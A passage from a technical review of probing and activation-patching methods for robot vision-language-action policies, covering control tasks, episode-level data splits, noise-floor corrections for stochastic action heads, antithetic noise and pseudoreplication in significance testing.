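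Control tasks test the probe's own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech label, so "cat" might be labelled an adverb wherever it appeared. Unlike shuffled labels, these can be predicted in new sentences, but only if the probe can identify the word and has memorised its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5, so memorising words could account for most of its accuracy on the real task.

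Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), so a researcher going by accuracy alone would have localised the information to the first layer. But the probes' selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

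*Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates a weakness in this method. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48 percent on a control task of the same kind. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The method relies on the assumption that learning random labels depends on the probe alone, but activations that clearly identify each word make any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the information from the activations.

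A probe trained on robot data can most obviously memorise the time. If a drawer is shut at the start of each episode and open at the end, a probe can predict its position fairly well by telling early frames from late ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in language models, where the target depends on how far along a chain of reasoning a state lies. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would do as well on these as on the real labels, but all 50 probes in the paper's main analysis did better on the real ones. Robotics researchers could likewise shuffle labels among frames with the same time step.

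*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) applies this idea to robots by comparing successful and failing episodes of the same task at the same time step. Probes on $\pi_{0.5}$ still ranked about 92 percent of the pairs correctly, and fell to chance with shuffled labels. The matching rules out the task and the elapsed time as explanations, but not the arm's position, which may already differ between a run that will succeed and one that will fail.

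### Why an episode must stay on one side of the split

None of these scores means much if frames from one episode are in both the training and the test data. Robot cameras often record 50 frames per second. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second covers only 2 mm between frames, so consecutive images look almost identical. If a researcher randomly assigns 80 percent of the frames to training, 96 percent of test frames (other than the first and last of an episode) have at least one direct neighbour in the training data. A method that copies the label of the most similar training frame would be off by about 2 mm, without learning how the gripper's position appears in an image.

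For this reason, *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) splits its data by whole episodes. One of its datasets has 127,500 frames but only 85 episodes, 68 for training and 17 for testing. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) reports a position probe with 16,000 training and 4,000 test frames drawn at random, and states that the result does not measure generalisation to new episodes. The risk is lower for Liao and Cao's data, because their 250 frame pairs have 213 different instructions and so must come from at least about that many recordings.

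A control task can reveal whether frames from the same episode have leaked between the training and test sets. The researcher assigns each episode a random number and trains the probe to predict it. If whole episodes are held out, the probe cannot predict their numbers, so R² should be zero or below. A high R² means that the probe is identifying episodes from its training data. Shuffling the labels of individual frames does not reveal the leak, because it also breaks the match between neighbouring frames' labels.

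### Reading the arm instead of the drawer

Even with a correct split and good baselines, a probe may still rely on something correlated with the target. To test this, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, built images in which the two vary separately. They trained linear probes on activations from SmolVLA, a small open VLA, and from OpenVLA, using ordinary simulated runs in which a robot opened a drawer or turned a faucet. For each task, they then took 12 new scenes and combined four robot poses with six positions of the drawer or faucet, which gave 24 images per scene.

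If the probe tracks the drawer, its prediction should change by as much as the drawer does while the arm stays still. Kim and colleagues call the ratio of the two changes the gain:

$$g_{sp} = \frac{\hat q_{spK} - \hat q_{sp1}}{q_{spK} - q_{sp1}}.$$

For scene $s$ and robot pose $p$, $q_{sp1}$ and $q_{spK}$ are the true positions at the two ends of the range, and $\hat q$ is the probe's prediction. A gain of 1 is ideal, and 0 means both ends produce the same prediction. If the drawer goes from 0 to 160 mm and the prediction only from 5 to 34 mm, the gain is 29/160, or 0.18. Averages over the 12 scenes were as follows.

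| Task and policy | Error on ordinary runs | Error on the new images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 0.076 rad | 0.670 rad | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 0.057 rad | 0.648 rad | 0.05 |

The probes appear excellent on ordinary runs, but on the new images they do worse than always guessing the middle of the range, which would give an average error of about 51 mm for the drawer and 0.42 rad for the faucet. A probe that assumed a closed drawer and added 18 percent of the true opening would be off by 74 mm on average, almost exactly the average error for SmolVLA. The robot poses came from early in a run, when the drawer is normally still shut, so the probes seem to infer most of the drawer's position from the arm.

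Kim and colleagues confirmed that such an inference works well. They predicted the drawer's position in ordinary runs to within 1.5 mm using only the time and the robot's configuration, without images, which was better than any of the VLA probes. Gains were just as low for nonlinear probes, for probes on $\pi_0$ and a later version of GR00T, and for probes on four image encoders that are not part of any policy. The problem therefore lies mainly in the data from ordinary runs. This is what *Dead Salmons* calls non-identifiability. The explanations "the probe tracks the drawer" and "the probe tracks the arm" fit those runs about equally well, and collecting more such runs would not distinguish them.

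The low gain does not mean that the activations lack the drawer's position. A probe fitted to ordinary runs can rely on the arm instead when the arm is a better predictor. When Kim and colleagues pooled only the tokens that show the drawer, the gain rose to 0.52 for SmolVLA and 0.51 for OpenVLA, although the error on ordinary runs also rose. Pooling only the faucet's tokens helped little, and in OpenVLA a region of equal size elsewhere in the image gave a higher gain. They also replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 of the new kind. For SmolVLA and the drawer, this cut the error on the new images from 52.6 to 26.5 mm but raised the error on ordinary runs from 37.4 to 53.1 mm.

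The new images show a wide-open drawer with the arm still far away, which hardly ever occurs in training. Kim and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether the probe's errors come from this unfamiliarity or from reliance on the arm. Unfamiliar images are still a fair test, because failing robots produce them too. In a separate set of 20 runs, a SmolVLA policy failed to open the drawer seven times. In all seven, the drawer was completely shut at the last prediction, but the probe's estimates ranged from 97 to 125 mm open. An engineer using this probe to detect failures would have missed all of them.

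The pattern did not reproduce for an object that can move freely. With a mug whose position varied by 6 cm, the gain was again low at 0.14, but the probe was already inaccurate on ordinary runs, with an error of 128 mm. In 26 of the 32 ordinary runs, the robot did not finish the task in time. The arm is probably a poorer guide to the position of a mug, which can start anywhere, than to that of a drawer, which slides on a rail and moves when the arm pulls it. In a follow-up, 43 of 64 new scenes met the physical requirements and five lay within the range of the training data, but none met both conditions. Kim and colleagues therefore did not calculate a gain for the follow-up, which is better than recording a gain of zero. Their evidence for accurate but unresponsive probes is limited to a drawer and a faucet in simulation.

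Bhardwaj and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026). They call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on data like the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works after a deliberate change to the inputs the quantity depends on. Gain measures how strongly the prediction responds to that change. But even a gain of 1 describes only the probe and doesn't show that the policy uses the quantity. On a stove task, Kim and colleagues' probe had a gain of 0.01, yet the policy succeeded in 60 of 64 runs, so the policy evidently did not need what the probe failed to read.

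### Readable, but does the policy use it?

Grant, Zhao and Wang found a clear case of readable but largely unused information in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). Linear probes could read task-relevant information from every VLA they examined, and in GR00T a probe identified the task with 100 percent accuracy at every layer. But their experiments on $\pi_{0.5}$ indicate that the policy needs an object's name in the instruction to start the task but doesn't use the name to decide where to go. When the objects were in new positions, its success rate fell from 92–98 percent to 8–38 percent.

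Finding the relevant information in a policy's activations when the robot fails does not by itself show that the fault lies in later processing. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion in *ProbeAct* about OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a regression head. They trained a probe, a four-layer neural network, to predict object positions from the activations at layer 8, using 50,000 examples with true positions from the simulator. In 300 episodes with rearranged objects, they compared the probe's error with the distance between the gripper and the target object when the gripper first closed. In successful episodes, the probe's error was 3.4 cm and the gripper was 7.8 cm from the object. In failed episodes, the gripper closed 34.9 cm from the object, while the probe's prediction was much closer.

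On failures, the gripper was roughly three times as far from the object as the probe's prediction. The exact ratio is uncertain because the paper gives the probe's error on failures as 10.4 cm in its table and 12.4 cm in its text. Over all episodes, the average was 6.9 cm for the probe and 23.6 cm for the gripper. If these are plain means over the same episodes, the gripper's figures imply that about 58 percent of the episodes failed, which would put the probe's error on failures at about 9.4 cm. That is closer to the table's figure, though it matches neither exactly.

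Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fault lies "exclusively" in the action head, but these measurements cannot establish that. The probe's own error at least triples in failed episodes, so either the activations at layer 8 or the probe's ability to read them gets worse. An error of 10 cm is more than a typical robot gripper can open, so an arm that moved exactly to the position the probe predicted would often miss. The fault could also lie in the many backbone layers between layer 8 and the action head. Probes at layer 28 still had an R² of 0.934 on validation data, but that figure is not specific to failed episodes.

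The comparison also favours the probe. It learned from the true positions of objects, whereas the policy learned from demonstrated movements. The probe only has to report where the objects are, while the policy has to choose the right one and reach it over many steps, during which small errors can add up. A gripper that closes 35 cm away may have gone to the wrong object, and that mistake could have arisen in the backbone. Zhang and colleagues have shown only that a separately trained decoder locates the object better than the policy reaches it. This is useful in practice, as their recovery system, which uses the probe, raised the success rate from 69.6 to 74.1 percent. But the system works by pushing the arm away from places where it has repeatedly failed to grasp, which could help whichever part of the policy was at fault.

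Activation patching could test the claim about the action head. The donor would be a successful run that differs from the failed run only in how the objects other than the target are arranged, with the arm and the target in the same places. The researcher would replace the head's input in the failed run with the donor's. If the predicted movement then turns towards the target, the head works when its input is good, and the fault arose earlier. If the movement stays wrong, the fault is more likely to be in the head.

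Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, both read a policy's activations and intervene on them. They break activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once, and name a feature after a concept such as "arm going down next" if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active. They then test the name on episodes not used to choose it. To test whether the policy uses a feature to choose its actions, they hold the feature at a high value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps with the named movement from at most 25 percent to at least 92 percent for 12 of 14 movements. Random features of equal strength had no such effect.

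This is much better evidence of use than a probe score, but a feature held at an unusually high value may steer the arm even if its normal values hardly affect it. Replacing the value with one from another ordinary run would be a fairer test. Ahmed and colleagues also intervene only on features for upcoming decisions, not on features for the state of the scene, such as "gripper near the bowl". Yet they rely on the "near the bowl" feature being inactive when they attribute a failure to closing the gripper too early rather than to misjudging the bowl's position. They have shown that this feature's name fits, but not that the policy uses the feature before closing the gripper.

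## Random sampling in the action output

An intervention on the activations can show that a policy uses a piece of information, but only if the change in the action can be distinguished from random variation. This is difficult with diffusion and flow-matching heads because their output varies from run to run. In Octo, Liao and Cao measured a distance of about 0.16 between the outputs of two unmodified runs on the same image. The effects they were looking for in the upper half of the network are smaller than that.

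### Where the noise floor comes from

Suppose a policy's sideways movement on one image averages 2.0 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Two runs on that image give 2.3 and 1.8 cm, a difference of +0.5 cm, and the next two give a difference of −0.4 cm. Over many pairs, these signed differences average to zero. But researchers who patch activations usually report a distance, which has no sign. The distances 0.5 and 0.4 cm average 0.45 cm, and adding more pairs will not bring that average to zero.

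For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected distance between two runs is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $1.13\sigma$, which is 0.56 cm in the example. This is the noise floor, the difference measured between two runs that differ only in their random draws. The distance between two action chunks combines the squared differences of all the numbers in them, so a positive difference in one dimension cannot cancel a negative difference in another.

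Averaging lowers the floor. If the researcher takes the mean of $N$ samples in each run before computing the distance, the standard deviation of each mean is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ and the floor becomes

$$f \approx \frac{1.13\,\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In the example, 4 samples bring it to 0.28 cm, 16 samples to 0.14 cm and 64 samples to 0.07 cm. Each halving requires four times as many samples.

Drawing more samples takes only modest compute in Octo, because Ghosh and colleagues designed the policy to run its backbone once per prediction and do all the denoising in the small action head. A researcher can therefore patch the backbone once, keep its output and draw thousands of samples from the head. Liao and Cao averaged 32 samples per action in a separate test of Octo's behaviour. If their patching runs used the same number, lowering the floor from 0.16 to 0.02 would take 64 times as many, or 2,048.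 Sampling takes more compute in a policy like $\pi_0$, where every sample needs ten passes through a far larger action head.

### Subtracting the floor

Liao and Cao correct for the noise floor with a self-swap. They replace the history tokens' activations at a given layer with the same run's own activations and measure the distance between the resulting action and the unpatched one. This swap changes nothing, so the whole distance is noise. They subtract it from the distance they measured with a donor's activations. The self-swap distance is above zero, which also shows that their two runs used different random draws.

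The table gives Liao and Cao's calibration values for ordinary, unobstructed images, except in the last column, which applies a different correction, explained below, to their figures. The unit has no simple physical meaning because the distance averages over position, rotation and gripper.

| Layer | Donor's activations | Self-swap (floor) | Plain subtraction | Subtracting squares, then taking the root |
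|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 | 0.151 | 0.515 | 0.649 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.150 | 0.149 | 0.259 |
| 6 | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| 11 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

Plain subtraction would be right if the noise simply added its own length to the effect. But the noise points in a random direction, so it lengthens the measured shift on some runs and shortens it on others. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the true shift in the mean action, and $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ the errors in the two averages. The expected squared distance is

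$$E\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{e}_2\|^2 = \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 + E\,\|\mathbf{e}_1 - \mathbf{e}_2\|^2 = \delta^2 + f^2.$$

The product of shift and noise averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point along the shift as against it. The squared distances therefore add, as in Pythagoras' theorem. A true effect of 0.12 with a floor of 0.16 gives a measured distance of 0.20, not 0.28. Subtracting the floor from the measured distance leaves 0.04, a third of the true effect.

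In general, for a true effect $\delta$ and a floor $f$, plain subtraction returns about $\sqrt{\delta^2 + f^2} - f$. For effects well below the floor, this is close to $\delta^2/2f$, so halving a small effect cuts the result to about a quarter. Large effects keep most of their size. Subtraction also shrinks differences between small effects more than differences between large ones. With a floor of 0.16, the true gap of 0.05 between effects of 0.50 and 0.55 comes out as 0.048, but the same gap between effects of 0.05 and 0.10 comes out as 0.021. A policy whose reliance on some information declined gradually from layer to layer would therefore seem to stop using it rather abruptly.

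A similar problem arises in magnetic resonance imaging, where a pixel's brightness is the length of a two-part signal with noise in both parts. *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning* shows that the measured brightness always exceeds the true brightness on average, and by more when the signal is weak. *Laplacian Eigenmaps Network-Based Nonlocal Means Method for MR Image Denoising* corrects for this by squaring the brightness and subtracting $2\sigma^2$, the constant bias that the noise adds to the square.

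### What happens to the cutoff at layer 6

Subtracting squares raises the estimate at layer 6 from 0.055 to 0.146. As a share of the effect at layer 0, the estimate rises from 11 to 22 percent at layer 6 and from 3 to 11 percent at layer 8.

The reliability of these small numbers depends on the error in the floor, which can be roughly estimated from the calibration values. A self-swap leaves the network unchanged at any layer, so the five floors should differ only by chance. Their mean is 0.157 and their standard deviation is about 0.007. The distance with a donor's activations exceeds the mean floor by about nine standard deviations at layer 6, about three at layer 8, and less than one at layer 11. The 0.036 in the table for layer 11 is therefore compatible with no effect. If the floor at that layer had been 0.166, as it was at layer 6, the difference of squares would have been negative.

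Octo's action still depends on the history tokens at layer 6, and probably at layer 8, so a claim that use stops at layer 6 is too strong. Liao and Cao, however, locate the cutoff by how much more the history tokens matter when the current frame is blacked out than when it is visible. In their main results, the two corrected contributions at layer 6 are 0.040 and 0.045. With a floor of 0.16 in both conditions, these correspond to true effects of about 0.12 and 0.13, which are nearly equal, so the bias cannot have hidden a large gap between them. A gap as big as the one at layer 4 would have appeared as about 0.05 at layer 6.

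It is still true that the influence of the history tokens falls steeply with depth, and that from about layer 6 blacking out the current frame no longer noticeably increases that influence. Liao and Cao's advice to add new information early in the network also still holds, since the tokens have the most influence there. But the cutoff is not absolute, because changing the history tokens at layer 6 can still disturb the robot's movements.

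The statement about the gap also requires the noise to be about the same in both conditions. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020), a paper on measuring brain activity, points out that noise biases all distances equally only if its variance is the same for all of them. A policy that can't see the current scene may well be less certain what to do, which would make its samples spread more widely. Liao and Cao's published calibration covers only unobstructed images. Subtracting a separate floor for the blacked-out images does not solve the problem, because a higher floor also shrinks any real effect more.

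For Octo, a higher floor under occlusion would mean that reliance on history rises more than Liao and Cao report, which supports their conclusion that the policy falls back on history in an emergency. For CronusVLA, a higher floor would weaken their conclusion. They report that its reliance on history falls from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current frame goes black, and they call this reversal their sharpest result. But a constant true effect of 0.11 would be measured as 0.050 with a floor of 0.10 and as 0.036 with a floor of 0.156. If they corrected CronusVLA's distances in the same way and its samples spread that much more under occlusion, the fall could be an artefact of the correction. Publishing the floors with and without occlusion would settle whether it is.

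### What the squared correction assumes

Subtracting squares assumes that the errors in the two runs are independent and that the patched run is as noisy as the unpatched one. The second assumption is doubtful, because a donor's history tokens do not match the current frame and could make the policy less certain. In that case, the self-swap would understate the noise and the last column of the table would be too high. But to explain the result at layer 6 without a shift in the mean action, the patch would have to multiply the variance of the samples by about 2.5, which would itself be an effect of the history tokens on the action. At layer 8, an increase of about 40 percent would be enough, so the evidence there is weaker.

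The rule is also exact only for averages of squared distances, whereas the published figures are averages of unsquared distances over many pairs of images. If the effect varies from pair to pair and the floor does not, the corrected figure lies between the mean effect and the root mean square. These can differ widely when the effects are very uneven. If one pair in ten had an effect of 0.5 and the others had none, the mean would be 0.05 and the root mean square 0.16. The figures in the last column are therefore estimates of what Liao and Cao's raw data would probably give, and calculating from the raw data would be better.

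### Distances from independent halves

Neuroscientists who compare patterns of brain activity have a correction that avoids most of these assumptions. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that a squared distance multiplies a noisy difference by itself, which biases the distance upward. The correction is to measure the difference twice, with independent noise, and multiply the two measurements.

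For a robot policy, the researcher splits the samples from each run into two halves, A and B. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the average unpatched action and $\mathbf{y}$ the average patched action in a half. The estimate is

$$\hat{\delta}^2 = (\mathbf{y}_A - \mathbf{x}_A)^\top (\mathbf{y}_B - \mathbf{x}_B).$$

If a patch does nothing, half A might give a difference of +0.12 in a single action dimension and half B −0.09, for a product of −0.011. For the next image, the differences might be +0.05 and +0.08, for a product of +0.004. Because the errors in the two halves are unrelated, positive and negative products are equally likely, and their average tends to zero. If the patch does shift the action, both halves contain the same shift, and the average product tends to the square of that shift.

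Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that this product is the same as a difference between two averages of squared distances:

$$\hat{\delta}^2 = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}.$$

$D_{\text{between}}$ averages two squared distances, each from the unpatched action in one half to the patched action in the other. $D_{\text{within}}$ averages the squared distance between the two unpatched actions and the squared distance between the two patched actions. It acts as a self-swap correction for squared distances. Unlike Liao and Cao's version, it also compares the patched run with itself, so the estimate stays correct when the patch changes the spread of the actions or when one condition is noisier than another.

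A researcher who has kept the individual samples can correct the squared distance between the two overall averages without choosing halves, by subtracting the variance of each average. This variance is the samples' variance summed over all action dimensions and divided by $N$. Liao and Cao recorded the spread of their samples along with the mean, so they could probably have made this correction without any self-swap runs.

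Estimates below zero are normal here when the true effect is zero, and discarding them would bring the bias back. Liao and Cao's main table lists the last layer's contributions as 0.000 in both conditions but the gap between them as +0.003. Values that both round to 0.000 cannot differ by that much, so Liao and Cao probably replaced negative values with zero before printing them. Caplette and Lippé warn about such limits. An earlier distance measure looked more consistent between recording sessions than theirs, but mainly because it capped values at 2, so those values were identical in every session. Without the cap, its consistency dropped sharply. It is also better to average the estimates of the squared effect over all image pairs and take the root once at the end, since a negative estimate has no real square root.

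### Using the same noise in both runs

The corrections so far remove the average contribution of the noise, but the noise still makes each estimate uncertain. A researcher can remove much of this uncertainty by using the same random draws in the patched and unpatched runs. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this for three VLAs and repeats its interventions with eight different draws. With shared noise, a self-swap should return zero, apart from rounding error, so any larger effect points to a fault in the code.

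Which draws the researcher has to share depends on the head. Flow matching normally uses randomness only for the starting chunk. Octo's diffusion head also adds fresh noise at every denoising step:

$$x^{k-1} = \alpha\left(x^k - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x^k, e, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right).$$

Here $x^k$ is the chunk with $k$ denoising steps left, $e$ is the backbone's output, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and the last term is the new random draw. Two runs that share only the starting chunk diverge from the first step. Seeding the random number generator identically before each run prevents this, as long as both runs draw random numbers in the same order.

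Shared noise works best if a given draw has the same effect on the action whatever the input. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *ε̃* that this is partly true. They generated actions from 64 noise samples for each of 120 inputs and measured how each sample moved the action from the average over all samples. For GR00T N1.7, they compared the direction of this shift between inputs using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.87 on recordings from one robot and 0.95 on recordings from another, so a noise sample that pushes the gripper left in one scene tends to push it left in others.

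The direction depends largely on the average of the noise over the chunk. A starting chunk contains one random number per time step for each action dimension. The average of these numbers is rarely exactly zero, and with ten steps it has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the numbers for sideways motion average +0.3, the whole movement tends to shift to that side. Lee and colleagues compared this average with the push it produced, averaged over all inputs, and found that the two point in nearly the same direction. The cosine was 0.98 in $\pi_0$, 0.96 in $\pi_{0.5}$, and 0.87 in GR00T N1.7, the lowest value.

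They explain the pattern with a simplified model, in which the correct actions for each input $c$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ across time steps. Flow matching with a perfectly trained network then produces

$$y = \mu_c + \Sigma_c^{1/2}\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. Robot movements are smooth, so neighbouring steps in a chunk are strongly correlated. $\Sigma_c^{1/2}$ therefore amplifies the part of the noise that is constant over time, relative to the part that jumps from step to step. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the constant part makes up 10 percent of the noise energy but accounts for 62 percent of the variance that noise causes in the actions.

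The same formula shows what shared noise can and cannot remove. Let the patch change the mean from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ and the covariance from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma'$. With the same $\epsilon$ in both runs, the difference is

$$y' - y = (\mu' - \mu) + \left(\Sigma'^{1/2} - \Sigma^{1/2}\right)\epsilon.$$

If the patch doesn't change the spread, the second term is zero and a single draw gives the exact shift in the mean. Otherwise, the result depends on the draw. Suppose the patch moves the mean by 1.0 cm and raises the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8 cm. A draw of $\epsilon = 1.5$ gives a difference of 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.45 cm, and a draw of −1.5 gives 0.55 cm, so an estimate from one shared draw could be off by almost half. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.30 cm with shared noise and 0.94 cm with independent noise, so a researcher using independent noise would need about ten times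 as many draws for the same precision.

A distance computed draw by draw also remains biased upward when the patch changes the spread. If the patch raised the standard deviation as before but left the mean unchanged, the shared-noise distance would average 0.24 cm. An ineffective patch would give zero, so this distance is evidence that the patch changed the action, but not that it moved the average action. To estimate the shift in the mean, researchers can combine shared noise with independent halves, using the same draws for the patched and unpatched runs within a half and new draws for the other half. Caplette and Lippé also propose a slightly more precise variant that includes distances within each half, but it requires independent noise in the two runs, so it would give wrong results here.

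### One noise sample for a whole experiment

The findings of Lee and colleagues also expose an easy mistake, which is to fix one noise sample for all unpatched runs and a different one for all patched runs. Every pair of runs then contains a false shift. Because a noise sample pushes the action in similar directions across scenes, the false shifts are similar too, and the result would look very consistent despite being wrong. If the shifts have a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 200 scenes leaves about 95 percent of the error from a single scene, compared with 7 percent if each scene had fresh noise.

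Even when both runs share their noise, using a different draw for each scene is safer. A single draw may make the policy respond unusually strongly or weakly to the patch, and adding more scenes with the same draw does not correct for that.

This applies to a different share of the noise in each policy. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the shift that is constant over the chunk made up 77 percent of the squared deviations caused by noise on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. In GR00T N1.7, it made up 29 percent on the same tasks, but only 4 to 5 percent on the recordings from the two robots. In those recordings, most of the noise changed the shape of the movement, and the measured cosines do not show whether those changes are also similar across scenes.

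### Pairing each draw with its opposite

Lee and colleagues also tested antithetic noise, running the policy once with $\epsilon$ and once with $-\epsilon$. In their formula, the noise pushes the two actions equally far in opposite directions, so they average to $\mu_c$ even if the patch changes the spread. In the example above, the draws of 1.5 and −1.5 gave differences of 1.45 and 0.55 cm, which average to the true 1.0 cm. In the trained policies $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, the two pushes were nearly opposite, with a cosine between −0.99 and −0.93.

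*Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much such pairs reduce sampling error. If the outputs for $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ times that of the same number of independent samples. With $\rho = -0.9$ the factor is 0.32, equivalent to having ten times as many independent samples. For simple properties of generated images, such as brightness and contrast, the pairs were 3 to 136 times as efficient as independent samples. The negative correlation also appeared with samplers that add noise at every step, as Octo's does. The gains were small for measures that depend on the image in a strongly nonlinear way, such as how well it matches a text.

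Distance is also nonlinear, so the researcher has to average the actions within each pair before computing distances between the averages. A researcher who splits the samples into halves has to keep both members of a pair in the same half, because otherwise the halves are not independent.

### When the average action hides the effect

All these methods estimate a shift in the mean action, but the mean can poorly summarize what a policy does. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a pretrained policy repeatedly in one scene with different noise and got both successes and failures. The mean of such attempts may resemble neither the successes nor the failures.

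A policy might pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left on half of its runs and 10 cm to the right on the other half. Suppose a patch makes it drive straight into the obstacle every time. The mean sideways position is zero both before and after the patch, so a correct estimate of the mean shift is zero, even though the patch has ruined the policy. Antithetic pairs would make this estimate more precise but would not reveal the failure.

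Comparing the whole distributions detects the change. One standard measure is the energy distance, which uses plain distances between individual samples:

$$D = 2\,E|X - Y| - E|X - X'| - E|Y - Y'|.$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent unpatched actions, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two independent patched ones. In the example, an unpatched and a patched action are always 10 cm apart. Two unpatched actions are 20 cm apart half of the time and otherwise identical, which averages 10 cm, and two patched actions are always identical. So $D$ = 2 × 10 − 10 − 0 = 10 cm. With squared distances, the result would be 2 × 100 − 200 − 0 = 0, because they measure only the difference in means, which is zero here. The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and noise does not bias it if the researcher never compares a sample with itself. However, it requires more samples, especially for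 action chunks with many dimensions.

With few draws, shared noise is also less useful when a policy has two or more distinct options. The formula of Lee and colleagues assumes a single peak. Their extension allows movements of almost any shape but still requires the average position over the chunk to follow a normal distribution, which a choice between left and right violates. Suppose a patch raises the share of left-hand passes from 50 to 60 percent by switching one draw in ten from right to left and leaving the other nine unchanged. Eight shared draws would have only a 57 percent chance of including at least one switch, and reaching 95 percent would take 29 draws.

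Liao and Cao answer the noise objection by pointing to the self-swap correction and to the agreement of their repeated runs and permutation tests, which check whether an effect could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the same appendix, they describe their claim as being about where history enters the action distribution, but their patching experiments compare only average actions. If the history tokens above layer 6 affected only how often Octo chooses one of two movements with the same mean, or how widely its samples spread, those comparisons would not detect the effect.

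## What repeated runs and significance tests establish

Liao and Cao apply three statistical checks to their patching results: bootstrap intervals, agreement between five random seeds, and a permutation test. They test whether the history tokens' influence differs when the current frame is black rather than visible. A difference appears in all three checks at layer 4 and in none at layer 6.

### What a study can repeat

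Repeating an experiment shows only how much the result varies with whatever the researcher changed. A patching study can change five things between repetitions.

| What changes | What the spread of results shows |
|---|---|
| Action noise | How precise the measurement is for one input and one donor |
| Donor | Whether the effect depends on which activations replace the originals |
| Frame pair | Whether the effect holds at other moments |
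| Scene | Whether the effect holds for other objects and surroundings |
| Training run | Whether the effect is peculiar to one set of trained weights |

Suppose the effect of a patch varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.10, and noise adds a standard deviation of 0.20 to each measurement. With $S$ scenes and $N$ noise draws per scene, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{S} + \frac{0.20^2}{S\,N}}.$$

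Ten scenes with 100 draws each give a standard error of 0.032, and more draws per scene would barely reduce it. A hundred scenes with one draw each give a standard error of 0.022 with a tenth as many runs. A researcher who treated the 1,000 runs on ten scenes as independent would report 0.007, less than a quarter of the true standard error.

Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. In *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined a sample of animal studies that treated parents and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46 percent of the studies, and only 22 percent had clearly replicated the right unit.

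Counting related samples as independent leaves the average unchanged but shrinks its standard error and p-value. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an evaluation on 3,200 overlapping trajectories that came from only four independent ones. The worst 5 percent accounted for 92.6 percent of the total error, and all of that came from two short stretches of data that were sampled repeatedly. The same problem arises when researchers generate many answers to one prompt with a language model. In one experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, counting every answer separately would have inflated the sample more than a hundredfold. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by using scenes as units.

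Liao and Cao used published policies without further training, so their five seeds can only change the noise, the frame pairs or the donors. *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot policy training, trains each configuration five times and counts each training run as one replicate, however many trials the robot performs. Without repeated training runs, Liao and Cao's results apply to the particular sets of weights they tested.

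### Bootstrap intervals and agreement between seeds

To compute a bootstrap interval, the researcher draws 200 gaps at random from the 200 measured ones, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher averages the drawn gaps and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of these averages. Liao and Cao obtained a gap of 0.054 at layer 4, with an interval from 0.028 to 0.079. At layer 6, the gap was −0.005, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.014.

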